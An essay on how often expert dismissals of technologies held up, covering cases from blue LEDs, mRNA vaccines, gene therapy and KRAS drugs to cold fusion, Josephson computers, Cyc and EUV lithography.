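Akasaki's group solved the crystal problem first. Researchers grew gallium nitride on sapphire, but the spacing of the atoms in the two crystals differs by about 16%, which filled the gallium nitride with defects called dislocations. In 1986 Akasaki's student Hiroshi Amano put a thin layer of aluminium nitride between them, and the gallium nitride came out clear. Akasaki says he had suggested such a layer, and Amano remembers trying it on a day when his equipment would not heat up properly. In 1987 a government agency granted 550 million yen to Akasaki and Toyoda Gosei, a car-parts maker that wanted to manufacture blue LEDs.

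By 1989 Akasaki and Amano had also made p-type gallium nitride, by adding magnesium and firing a beam of electrons at the crystal. Nobody knew why the beam helped until Shuji Nakamura, an engineer at the chemical company Nichia, explained it in 1992. Hydrogen from the manufacturing process was bonding to the magnesium and disabling it. Heat from the beam drove the hydrogen out, and baking the crystal did the same and cost less. Nakamura had already built equipment that grew more even crystals. He and a colleague then made good layers of indium gallium nitride, an alloy that allowed much brighter LEDs, and Nichia announced a bright blue LED in November 1993.

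Most researchers trying to make a blue LED had been working with zinc selenide rather than gallium nitride (GaN). In his Nobel lecture, *Background Story of the Invention of Efficient Blue InGaN Light Emitting Diodes*, Nakamura (2014) recalls colleagues saying "GaN has no future". They dismissed it because specialists believed that an efficient, long-lasting LED needed fewer than 1,000 dislocations per square centimetre. Zinc selenide met that limit, but gallium nitride had about a billion. The rule came from other semiconductors, and pure gallium nitride seemed to fit it too.

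Indium gallium nitride turned out to be an exception because it shines brightly despite a billion dislocations. Small indium-rich spots may capture the electrons before they reach a defect, but Nakamura said in 2014 that nobody was sure why it works. Zinc selenide had a different weakness. It deteriorated badly, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Release of the world’s first commercial indium-gallium-nitride / gallium-nitride blue LED*. The critics had reasoned sensibly from the materials they knew, but their rule did not hold for an alloy that nobody had yet grown well.

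Nakamura's account suggests that few people were working on gallium nitride in 1992. He says that about 500 people attended the zinc selenide sessions at a leading Japanese conference that year, while about five attended the gallium nitride sessions, including the chairman, the speaker and himself. But Lécuyer and Ueyama describe gallium nitride as a major research field by then, with hundreds of researchers in industry. They also cite a US Navy research manager's estimate that three-quarters of the university researchers who had worked on gallium arsenide in the 1980s had switched to gallium nitride by 1992. Differences between Japan and America may explain some of the discrepancy, and either figure could be exaggerated.

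Lécuyer and Ueyama show that Nakamura built on work at RCA, Nagoya and the telephone company NTT. They attribute much of his fame to Nichia's publicity during a patent dispute with Toyoda Gosei. They also report that Toyoda Gosei's managers later believed the company would never have entered the field if it had already employed semiconductor specialists, because they would have advised against it.

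The blue LED has done more than RCA hoped. Tietjen wanted it for flat televisions, and LEDs now light the screens of many televisions, though a separate liquid-crystal layer forms the picture. A blue LED coated with phosphor also produces white light. By 2014 the best white LEDs gave about 300 lumens per watt, compared with 16 for a traditional bulb and 70 for a fluorescent tube.

### Messenger RNA medicines

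Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. Injecting the right mRNA can, in principle, get a patient's cells to make a vaccine ingredient or a missing protein. Researchers showed in 1990 that mRNA injected into mouse muscle produced protein, and in 1993 that an mRNA flu vaccine could provoke an immune response in mice.

Many scientists doubted that mRNA would ever be useful in medicine because it breaks down easily, a concern described in *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg, 2023), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine. DNA is sturdier and seemed more promising, but early DNA vaccines that worked in small animals did poorly in people. One likely reason is that DNA has to reach the cell's nucleus, whereas mRNA only has to enter the cell. Vaccine researchers then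 turned to harmless viruses as carriers, and only a small group kept working on mRNA.

Besides being fragile, synthetic mRNA set off the body's defences against viruses, which caused inflammation and made cells produce less protein. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania first saw signs of this when they added mRNA to dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to an infection. They initially thought the reaction was useful, because they wanted to make vaccines.

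In 2005 Karikó and Weissman published an experiment that showed how to avoid the reaction. They exposed dendritic cells to RNA from several sources and measured the alarm signals the cells released. Bacterial RNA and RNA made in the laboratory caused a reaction, but mRNA from animal cells did not. Animal cells slightly alter many of the bases in their RNA, the chemical letters of its code. Karikó and Weissman therefore made mRNA with altered bases and found that changing one of the four, uridine, prevented the dendritic cells from reacting. They later found that cells made more protein from the altered mRNA.

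The mRNA still needed protection on its way into cells. Because mRNA has a negative charge, positively charged fats could hold it, but they had harmful side effects. Pieter Cullis's group at the University of British Columbia developed fats whose charge depends on acidity. In acid they are positively charged and trap the mRNA in tiny particles. In the blood, which is not acidic, they lose their charge and become less toxic. Companies then screened large numbers of these fats to find more effective ones.

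The two vaccines that succeeded in 2020, from Pfizer and BioNTech and from Moderna, used both altered uridine and these particles. They were 95% and 94% effective, respectively, at preventing COVID-19 with symptoms. In the Pfizer trial, 8 people who received the vaccine fell ill, 95% fewer than the 162 in a placebo group of about the same size.

A third company, CureVac, tested a vaccine without altered bases at a lower dose. People who received it produced fewer antibodies that could block the virus. Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg think this supports the view that altered bases made an effective dose tolerable. They add that CureVac ran its trial later, when more resistant variants were spreading, so the trials aren't directly comparable.

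It is harder to document who dismissed mRNA. Karikó has said that funders repeatedly rejected her grant applications and that her university demoted her in 1995. But a rejected application may show only that reviewers preferred other projects. *mRNA vaccines for infectious diseases* (Chaudhary, Weissman and Whitehead, 2021) calls the technology "a scepticism-inducing idea", but it was written after the technology had succeeded, and Weissman was one of the inventors. The 2005 paper attracted little attention, and *The Critical Contribution of Pseudouridine to mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* says that some researchers still thought unaltered mRNA would be better for treatments that use the immune system. They may have been partly right, because some recent cancer vaccines that use unaltered mRNA have produced immune responses in patients.

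*The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021) says that hundreds of scientists had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades before the pandemic. CureVac was founded in 2000, BioNTech in 2008 and Moderna in 2010, so investors were backing the idea well before it was proven. The pandemic then brought far more money and let companies run stages of testing at the same time. Without the pandemic, the revival would probably have come later.

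Supporters of mRNA promised treatments as well as vaccines. Karikó originally wanted patients' cells to make therapeutic proteins, and researchers were still developing such treatments when she won the Nobel Prize in 2023. *Two Classes of Protein Therapeutics* explains that altered bases weaken the immune reaction but don't eliminate it, and that the remaining reaction grows with the dose. This is a bigger problem for replacing a missing protein than for vaccination, because replacement may take large, repeated doses.

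### Gene therapy

Gene therapy usually gives a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene. Like mRNA, the gene needs a carrier, most often a virus with its harmful genes removed. The first approved trial for an inherited disease began in 1990. In 1995 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health reported that no trial had yet clearly shown that the treatment worked. The panel criticised researchers for overselling the field but recommended more basic research rather than abandoning the field.

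Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disease, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Diet and drugs were keeping his illness under control. Researchers put a large dose of a modified adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds, into the artery that supplies the liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then halted gene therapy trials at the university's institute.

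Meanwhile, doctors in Paris and London were treating about 20 boys born without a working immune system. They took stem cells from each boy's bone marrow, used a different kind of virus to insert the missing gene, and returned the cells. Most of the boys gained a working immune system, one of the field's first clear successes. But five of the boys later developed leukaemia, and one died. The virus had inserted the new gene at unpredictable places in the boys' DNA. In some cells it landed near a gene that can cause cancer, and a powerful genetic switch in the virus turned that gene on. In early 2003 the FDA suspended more than two dozen trials that used similar viruses.

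Researchers dealt with the two dangers separately. For treatments that insert a gene permanently, they removed the switch that had activated the cancer gene. They also began using lentiviruses, a group that includes HIV, because these are less likely to insert their cargo next to the start of a gene. For the eye, liver and nerves, many turned to adeno-associated virus, a small virus that isn't known to cause disease and mostly leaves its cargo outside the cell's chromosomes. The laboratory of James Wilson, who had directed the institute where Gelsinger died, discovered the type of this virus that later carried a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

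European regulators approved a gene therapy for a rare disorder of fat metabolism in 2012, but hardly anyone used it. The FDA approved its first gene therapies in 2017, including Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness. A year after treatment, about two-thirds of the patients treated in Luxturna's main trial could complete an obstacle course in the dimmest light tested, while nobody in the untreated group could. The FDA approved a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy in 2019. In an early trial, all 15 babies were alive at 20 months of age without permanent help from a breathing machine, compared with 8% of untreated babies in an earlier study.

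These are large benefits, but the original hope was to treat inherited disease in general, and gene therapy so far treats only a small number of conditions. Some treatments cost millions of dollars, and high doses of virus can still be fatal. In 2025, two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after gene therapy.

Gene therapy is also the weakest of the four examples of expert dismissal. The 1995 panel criticised its results and regulators stopped some trials because they were unsafe, but neither said that gene therapy would never work. Anyone who concluded from the deaths that those viruses were too dangerous would have been largely right, because the field recovered mainly by changing them.

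### Drugs against KRAS

KRAS is a protein that helps control cell growth. It switches on when it binds a small molecule called GTP, and off when it converts the GTP to a related molecule, GDP. Some mutations keep it switched on too much, which drives many cancers of the lung, bowel and pancreas. Scientists had identified KRAS by the early 1980s, but according to *Structural perspectives on recent breakthrough efforts toward direct drugging of RAS*, regulators did not approve a drug targeting it until 2021.

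*Precision Targeting of KRAS-Mutant Cancers* explains why researchers called KRAS "undruggable". Most drugs work by binding to a pocket on a protein, and the surface of KRAS seemed too smooth. The obvious pocket is the one that holds GTP, but KRAS binds GTP so tightly that a drug could not easily displace it. It was also hard to stop KRAS from touching the proteins it signals to.

Drug companies therefore tried to attack KRAS indirectly. To work, KRAS needs an enzyme to add a fatty anchor that attaches it to the cell's outer membrane. Some companies developed drugs to block that enzyme, but the drugs failed in patients, partly because another enzyme can add a different anchor. Others tried to block the proteins that KRAS activates. *Targeting KRAS mutations* explains that these drugs often disappointed because they were toxic or because cancer cells compensated.

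In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco found a way to target KRAS directly. The researchers chose a mutation called G12C, which gives the protein a cysteine, an amino acid that can form a permanent bond with certain chemicals. They screened small molecules for ones that would bond to this cysteine, and some of these settled into a previously unknown pocket in the protein. *Binding modes of the KRAS(G12C) inhibitors GDC-6036 and LY3537982* explains that earlier researchers had missed the pocket because it isn't fully visible in images of KRAS unless a molecule is already inside.

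This got around two of the old objections. The drug fits into a pocket on the protein, and it doesn't have to displace GTP because it attaches while KRAS is switched off and keeps it off. It also spares normal KRAS, which lacks the cysteine. The first such drug, sotorasib, won FDA approval in May 2021 for some patients with advanced lung cancer, according to *The path to the clinic*.

Sotorasib's benefit was modest. In the trial that led to its approval, tumours shrank substantially in a little over a third of patients. In a later trial, patients on sotorasib typically went 5.6 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 4.5 months for patients on docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy drug. The patients on sotorasib did not live longer overall. The G12C mutation is also rare in pancreatic cancer, where KRAS matters most.

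A newer drug, daraxonrasib, has done much more for patients with pancreatic cancer. It acts on several forms of KRAS and its close relatives while they are switched on. It attaches to another protein in the cell, and the pair then covers the surface that KRAS uses to pass on its signal. The FDA approved it in August 2026 for patients whose pancreatic cancer has spread and who have already had treatment or cannot take combination chemotherapy. In the main trial, patients on daraxonrasib lived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months on chemotherapy (OncLive, *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, 2026). The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 7.2 months, compared with 3.6 months on chemotherapy (Shroff, *Daraxonrasib extends survival in metastatic pancreatic cancer*, 2026).

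That is a big improvement for a cancer with few good treatments, but it is not a cure. *Daraxonrasib’s Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition* (Wahner, 2026) describes how developers are now testing RAS drugs earlier in treatment, in other cancers and in combinations.

"Undruggable" is hard to score as right or wrong because the word is ambiguous. It was wrong if it meant that no drug could ever attack KRAS directly, but for about thirty years it was a fair description of what chemists could do with the methods they had. The reviews cited here all appeared after the 2013 discovery and may exaggerate the earlier pessimism. The money that companies spent on indirect approaches is better evidence that they took the objections seriously. But some researchers kept trying to target KRAS directly, and the 2013 discovery followed decades of work on the protein.

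### Rivals and delays

In three of the four cases, many researchers had moved to a rival approach that avoided the known obstacle. Zinc selenide had fewer defects than gallium nitride, DNA was sturdier than mRNA, and the indirect drugs did not need a pocket on KRAS. Each rival then ran into its own obstacle. The strength of a dismissal based mainly on a rival's advantages therefore depends on how good the evidence is that the rival works, because its supporters may not have discovered its worst problem yet.

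All four technologies took more than ten years from the start of the stall to come into regular use, so a critic at that point could correctly have ruled out regular use within a decade, but not forever. The lengths in the table are approximate because they depend on which event marks the start. For mRNA and KRAS, they include years of steady research as well as years of little progress.

| Technology | Length of stall | Stated obstacle | What removed it |
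|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium nitride blue LEDs | 19 years, from RCA's closure of its project (1974) to Nichia's bright LED (1993) | Poor crystals and no p-type material | An aluminium nitride layer, magnesium with an electron beam or heat, and indium gallium nitride |
| mRNA medicines | About 30 years, from the first injections in mice (1990) to the COVID-19 vaccines (2020) | Fragile molecules and, as researchers later learned, immune reactions | Altered uridine and fatty particles |
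| Gene therapy | 18 years, from Gelsinger's death (1999) to the first US approvals (2017) | Immune reactions to the virus, and leukaemia | Different viruses, and removal of the switch that activated a cancer gene |
| KRAS drugs | About 40 years, from the discovery of the protein's role in cancer (early 1980s) to sotorasib (2021) | No usable pocket, and a very tight grip on GTP | A hidden pocket, and molecules that bond permanently to the mutant protein |

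## Which dismissed technologies stayed dead?

*Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) quotes the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who in 1990 named three technologies that engineers had seriously tried and then dropped: computers built from superconducting switches called Josephson junctions, magnetic bubble memory, and the battery-powered car. Landauer thought all three had deserved a proper trial, and he warned that a decision to drop such things "may not last forever". Battery cars now sell in their millions, but bubble memory has disappeared, and almost every computer still runs on silicon chips rather than Josephson junctions. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, though Landauer named them before these outcomes were known.

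A technology can stay dead because the effect it relied on was never real, because a competing technology met the same need first, or because it works but nobody thinks it is worth the price. A cheaper material or problems with a competitor could still revive a technology that works, but not one that relies on an effect that doesn't exist.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory cell. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. The cell gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry, so they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Fusion normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees, and a benchtop cell that did the same might have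 supplied almost unlimited energy.

The US energy secretary asked an advisory panel to investigate cold fusion. Its draft report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive". *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) sets out the panel's reasons. Thirteen of the 18 experiments it considered had found no excess heat. Where researchers did report heat, the products of fusion were missing. One watt of fusion power should create about a trillion atoms of helium or tritium every second, but some groups reported only about 10,000 atoms of tritium a second. Deuterium atoms also sit at least 0.17 nanometres apart in palladium, more than twice as far apart as in an ordinary deuterium molecule, so the metal doesn't squeeze them together.

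The US Department of Energy's panel on cold fusion advised against a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments, and the department accepted both recommendations in 1990. Supporters could object that the panel had judged cold fusion by what physicists knew about hot fusion, but they then had to explain how their reaction could produce heat without the usual radiation.

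The Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004 at the request of a group of scientists. According to its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions*, the 18 reviewers were about evenly split on whether the cells produced excess power. Two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions did not find it conclusive, and only one was convinced. Most said that researchers could not repeat the effects reliably and that the effects had not grown in more than ten years of work.

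Google then paid for a third investigation, and *Nature* published the results in 2019. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) says the investigation cost $10 million and involved about 30 researchers. An Italian group had reported excess heat from nickel powder, but the researchers found none in 420 samples. They also ran a version of an older Los Alamos experiment for weeks at a time without detecting extra tritium. The test of palladium was less thorough. Supporters say fusion may start once the metal holds 0.875 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom, and the team passed that level only twice in several dozen attempts. The researchers left open the possibility that cold fusion is real.

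Some of them later studied what happens when a beam of deuterium hits a metal that already contains deuterium. In 2025 a Canadian group used electrochemistry to pack more deuterium into the metal, which raised the fusion rate by 15%. Nature Asia reports that the output was about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. In July 2026 a team from the University of California, Davis and Berkeley Lab reported that the fusion rate in metal foils stops falling once the beam energy drops below a certain level. At the lowest energies, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times the one predicted for isolated nuclei, mainly because the predicted rate is almost zero. Jeremy Munday, one of the researchers, says in Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* that the rate is still far too small for energy production.

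The 1989 panel's view that cold fusion would not become a useful source of energy has held for 37 years. Many physicists went further at the time and insisted that fusion could not occur to any measurable degree at room temperature, a claim that is less secure. Konrad Czerski, a Polish physicist whose group found a similar effect, thinks it comes from deuterium fusing at ordinary temperatures, though the American team explains it differently. If he is right, those physicists were wrong, but cold fusion still has not revived as a power source.

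### Airships, bubble memory and Josephson computers

Rigid airships, which hold their gas in bags inside a metal frame, were in regular use before they died out. The *Graf Zeppelin* carried paying passengers between Germany and Brazil in the 1930s. Critics said that the large, light structures were too fragile for bad weather and that hydrogen was too dangerous. Britain gave up its programme after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 killed 36. A lack of helium, which doesn't burn and which the United States refused to export to Germany, doesn't seem to fully explain the failure, because the US Navy lost two large helium airships, in 1933 and 1935. By 1939 flying boats were taking passengers across the Atlantic in about a day, less than half the time an airship needed.

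A few airships still carry passengers. Godlewski (2026), in *Navigating the Modern Goodyear Zeppelin NT Over London's Skyline*, describes a flight over the city in an airship with only a partial frame. Xinhua's *China's homegrown airships lift off from test field into commercial skies* (2026) reports 44 firm orders for the AS700, which carries up to ten people. Neither is a rigid airship that takes passengers across oceans. The closest is Pathfinder 1, a rigid prototype in California, which first landed away from its home airfield in October 2026. It was still making test and training flights in December, according to the Oakdale Leader's *FLOAT ON BY*.

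Bell Labs developed magnetic bubble memory in the late 1960s. It stored data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film, and a rotating magnetic field moved the spots past a reader. It had no moving parts and kept its contents when the power was off, so manufacturers hoped it would replace disk drives. But disks and memory chips became cheaper too quickly for it to compete. Texas Instruments, National Semiconductor and Rockwell left the business in 1981, and Intel followed later in the decade. Bubble memory remained in use for a while in military and factory equipment, where dust and vibration could ruin a disk. IBM later worked on a related design called racetrack memory, which has not reached the market.

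Bubble memory was supposed to displace disks, but flash memory eventually did so instead. An engineer who dismissed bubble memory in 1981 was right, but the broader prediction that solid-state storage would never displace disks was wrong.

The Josephson computer lost to silicon, but IBM took nearly 20 years to reach that conclusion. A Josephson junction is an extremely thin insulator between two superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when very cold. Current crosses the insulator freely until a small magnetic field or extra current makes the junction resistive, so it can act as a switch. Hayakawa (1986), in *Josephson computer technology*, says that such a switch could operate in under ten trillionths of a second and used about a thousandth of the power of a semiconductor device. Engineers could therefore pack the switches closer together without overheating them,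 shortening the distance signals had to travel.

At its peak, IBM's Josephson project employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year, a quarter of which the National Security Agency paid. In 1980 IBM asked a committee under the physicist Emerson Pugh to estimate how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years and whether Josephson chips could overtake it. The committee thought a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. It also found a flaw in how the junctions reset. Once a junction switches, it stays that way until the current stops, so every junction has to reset at the end of each cycle. Occasionally one fails to reset, and this becomes more likely as the computer gets faster.

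At the end of 1980, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel IBM's Josephson project. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought the project had been so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the technology was at fault. IBM gave him two years to find out. A second study then concluded that fixing the reset problem would slow the chips down, that Josephson memory would be hard to shrink, and that silicon had pulled further ahead. IBM ended the project on 23 September 1983.

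Japan's attempt helps to answer Logue's objection because it had different managers and better materials than IBM's, but silicon still won. IBM had mostly used lead alloys, which were soft and unreliable, while Japanese laboratories moved to tougher niobium compounds. One of them built a complete four-chip computer that ran a billion instructions a second, according to Tech Monitor. But Mody says the Japanese programme of 1981 to 1989 reached the same conclusion as IBM's.

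Start-ups are now trying again because AI uses so much electricity. Snowcap Compute raised $23 million in June 2025 and expected its first chip by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Great Sky announced a partnership with the Belgian research centre imec on 1 December 2026. IBM's decision was right for the 15 years that Pugh's committee considered, even if one of these companies succeeds.

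Mody also shows that critics who turn out to be right can be remembered as more sceptical than they were. Landauer and his IBM colleague Robert Keyes are now famous for their scepticism about such schemes, yet in 1975 Keyes called Josephson devices "the most likely candidate" for much larger and faster computers. According to Mody, the two men were unconvinced but open to persuasion. Counting them as early, firm dismissers would credit experts with a forecast they never made.

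### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a bomber that could stay in the air for days on nuclear power. One design heated the air in a jet engine by passing it through a reactor instead of burning fuel. Engineers ran jet engines this way on the ground in Idaho. A converted bomber carried a working reactor on test flights to check the crew's shielding, but flew on its ordinary engines.

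Nuclear-powered aircraft were physically possible, but the shielding was extremely heavy and a crash could have scattered radioactive material. In 1956 the US Air Force decided that its proposed nuclear bomber was not feasible as an operational aircraft. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". By then long-range missiles and nuclear submarines were taking over the bomber's intended role. The Soviet Union flew a reactor on a bomber between 1961 and 1965 without using it for propulsion, and did not develop the idea further.

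Russia said in October 2025 that Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, had flown 14,000 kilometres. That would refute anyone who said a reactor could never power flight, but it doesn't refute Kennedy's advisers, because a missile has no crew to shield.

### The Fifth Generation and Cyc

One of the most ambitious failures in AI was Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt at symbolic, rule-based AI that began in 1982 and spent roughly $400 million over ten years. Its planners wanted computers that would hold conversations, translate languages and reason from large stores of expert knowledge. They planned to use many processors drawing logical inferences at the same time.

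The project alarmed American and European governments, but in 1983 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a scathing review of a book that promoted it. The Japanese engineers did build fast parallel machines for logic. However, ordinary workstations had improved so much by 1992 that few people wanted special ones, and the project never delivered the conversation and translation. The planners were right that AI would need many processors working in parallel, but the programs that eventually used them were neural networks rather than logic programs.

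Cyc began in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had set up partly in response to Japan. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, thought that programs failed because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that a person can't be in two places at once. He planned to have his staff write this knowledge by hand as logical rules until Cyc had enough of them to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the late 2010s Cyc had about 25 million rules and assertions, after well over 1,000 person-years of work, and still could not learn the rest by reading.

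Cyc was useful enough for Lenat's company to find some paying customers. But language models now answer everyday common-sense questions far better, and they learned from text that nobody had to turn into rules. It is hard to argue that Cyc never had enough money for a fair test, since the project lasted four decades and accumulated about a hundred times as many rules as Lenat first estimated it would need.

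### Hubert Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued against this approach long before either project began. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early successes encouraged them to continue with methods that could not produce gold. He developed the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), writing that people handle everyday situations with know-how they can't fully express as rules. A program that has only explicit facts needs a rule for which facts matter now, another rule for when that rule applies, and so on without end. People avoid the problem because their bodies, needs and upbringing already make some things stand out.

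Cyc was close to a direct test of Dreyfus's argument, and the result supported it. Nobody has reached general common sense by writing rules, though symbolic methods remain useful for planning, searching and checking. Dreyfus's dismissal of the rule-writing approach was among the best in the history of AI.

Hubert Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of digital computers in general. His 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, sorted tasks into four groups. He thought computers could only partly manage the group that included chess and go, and could not manage the one that included translation and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns. Computers have since beaten the best players at both games, and neural networks translate and recognise images well.

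Dreyfus had good reasons to rule out programs that follow hand-written rules, but he treated them as the only thing a computer could do. His defenders can reply that his argument never applied to neural networks, which don't follow such rules. His conclusion still fails, because these networks run on digital computers and most of them have no body. Dreyfus later gave neural networks a cautious welcome, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human bodies and needs.

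Many AI researchers did not accept Dreyfus as an expert. Seymour Papert answered him in 1968 with a paper subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. A strict count of expert dismissals might leave Dreyfus out. But collections of bad predictions include Newcomb's, though he was an outsider to aeronautics. Counting outsiders only when they are wrong makes dismissals look less reliable than they are.

### Fusion power and supersonic flight

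Almost every dead technology still has a few enthusiasts working on it, so a case should count as undecided only if a current attempt could plausibly show whether the dismissal was right. The attempt has to be large enough and close enough to the original promise to do that. Commercial fusion power and supersonic passenger flight meet this standard, and the new superconducting chips are borderline.

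Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had worked on fusion for years, dismissed the main approach to it in *The Trouble with Fusion* (1983). He argued that even a working fusion reactor would be larger, more complicated and more expensive than an ordinary nuclear reactor. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had put in, but the lasers drew about 100 times as much energy from the grid as the target released. No fusion reactor yet supplies electricity to the grid. Governments and companies are spending billions on fusion, including more than €20 billion on the ITER reactor in France. Neither the laser result nor the lack of a power station settles Lidsky's claim, which was about cost.

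Supersonic passenger flight is also undecided, but the open question is whether it can make money. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, which refutes anyone who said that it couldn't be done. But only two airlines flew it regularly, and the British and French governments never recovered its development costs, so critics who said that supersonic travel would never pay have been right so far. The American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and NASA's X-59, designed to soften the sonic boom, first flew that October.

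Counting undecided cases differently can change the revival rate considerably. This section described seven technologies or projects that stayed dead, and the previous two sections described five revivals. Leaving out fusion and supersonic flight, which are undecided, gives a revival rate of 5 in 12, or 42%. Counting both as failures lowers it to 36%, and counting both as eventual successes raises it to 50%. Treating superconducting computers as undecided too widens the range to 36% to 57%. These cases are hand-picked, so none of the figures is a base rate.

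Leaving out undecided cases probably inflates the revival rate, because revivals are quicker to confirm than failures. Suppose that 20 years after experts dismissed 100 technologies, 10 have revived, 20 are clearly dead and 70 are still undecided. Dropping the 70 gives a revival rate of 33%. If seven of those 70 eventually revive, the true rate is 17%.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Most dead technologies leave far fewer records than these did. IBM's Josephson project is documented in company archives, magazine articles and interviews with its veterans because IBM was famous and spent so much on it. Few people remember the AT&T and Sperry Josephson projects, which were about a tenth of the size. Fewer still remember the cryotron, an earlier superconducting switch that General Electric and most of its competitors abandoned in the early 1960s. The engineers who dropped it in favour of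 silicon were right, but their dismissal appears on no popular list of predictions.

Renaming a technology can also hide its failures. When Juri Matisoo began IBM's work on Josephson junctions, he called his device "cryotron-like", and a manager suggested avoiding the word because IBM had abandoned the cryotron. Researchers likewise moved from "cold fusion" to "low energy nuclear reactions". A search for only the old name could miss the later attempts, and a search for only the new one could miss the experts' earlier rejection.

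Dismissals look wrong more often than they are when historians record revivals more reliably than failures. Suppose that 10 of 100 dismissed technologies revive, and that historians record every revival but only one in five of the failures. The record will contain 10 revivals and 18 failures, so dismissals will seem to be wrong 36% of the time when the true figure is 10%. The one-in-five share is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

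A technology counts here as having stayed dead only if people tried to develop it after experts dismissed it. Cold fusion qualifies because believers kept working on it and the US government reviewed it twice. But if a dismissal was so convincing that nobody tried again, the case isn't counted, even though the expert may well have been right.

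## Can a failing dismissal be recognised in advance?

People wrote about most of the cases above because they already knew the outcomes. To find out whether anyone could have spotted the mistaken dismissals early, it helps to look at several technologies that experts compared before knowing the outcome. The chip industry made such a comparison in the late 1990s, when it was looking for a new way to print circuits.

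### The contest to replace optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. The smallest feature it can print is

*R* = *k*₁λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and *k*₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. Shorter wavelengths print finer circuits, but no known material is transparent much below 157 nanometres, as Diefendorff (2000), in *Extreme Lithography*, explains. The industry therefore expected to need a machine without ordinary lenses.

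There were four main candidates. Proximity X-ray lithography used no lens and held the mask a few thousandths of a millimetre above the wafer. Electron projection and ion projection used beams of charged particles instead of light. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) used light with a wavelength of about 13 nanometres, which glass and air absorb, so it needed mirrors in a vacuum. Each mirror reflected only about 70% of the light, so about 8% was left after seven mirrors (0.7⁷).

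VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024) reports that in 1997 a task force at SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, judged EUV less likely to succeed than the other three options. Solid State Technology's *Sematech litho meeting* (1998) says that X-ray was the most highly developed option and that SCALPEL, a form of electron projection from Lucent, reportedly won an informal straw poll at an international meeting of researchers that November. By 2000 EUV had moved into the lead, with electron projection close behind. Electronic Design's *Lithographers Look To EUV And EPL For Future Solutions* reports a workshop survey that favoured the same two for the finest features.

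Critics had a serious objection to each candidate. Proximity X-ray printing could not shrink the image, so the pattern on the mask had to be as small as the circuit itself. Hiroo Kinoshita, who worked on X-ray lithography in Japan around 1983, found the machines and resists adequate but the masks too hard to make. The particles in an electron or ion beam repel each other, so a beam strong enough to print quickly blurs the image, while a weaker beam is too slow for a factory.

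Many people doubted that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography could work at all. When Kinoshita presented an early image in 1986, the audience treated it as "a big fish story", he recalls in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2005). Reviewers of a similar American proposal that year said chips would never need features as small as 0.1 microns (0.0001 millimetres). Later critics focused on flaws in the masks, weak light sources and cost. *Cost analysis on the next-generation lithography technology* (1999) found that X-ray lithography was the most cost-effective option and that EUV was too slow to compete.

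Only EUV reached mass production. Canon decided in 2000 to end its X-ray work, and Nikon gave up on electron projection in 2005. But in 2005 EUV looked close to failure too. VerWey quotes a conference speaker who predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." According to IEEE Spectrum's *I Believe in EUVL I Do I Do*, Chris Mack, a well-known critic, bet his Lotus car that nobody would submit an EUV paper to a major conference in 2011. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, and products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

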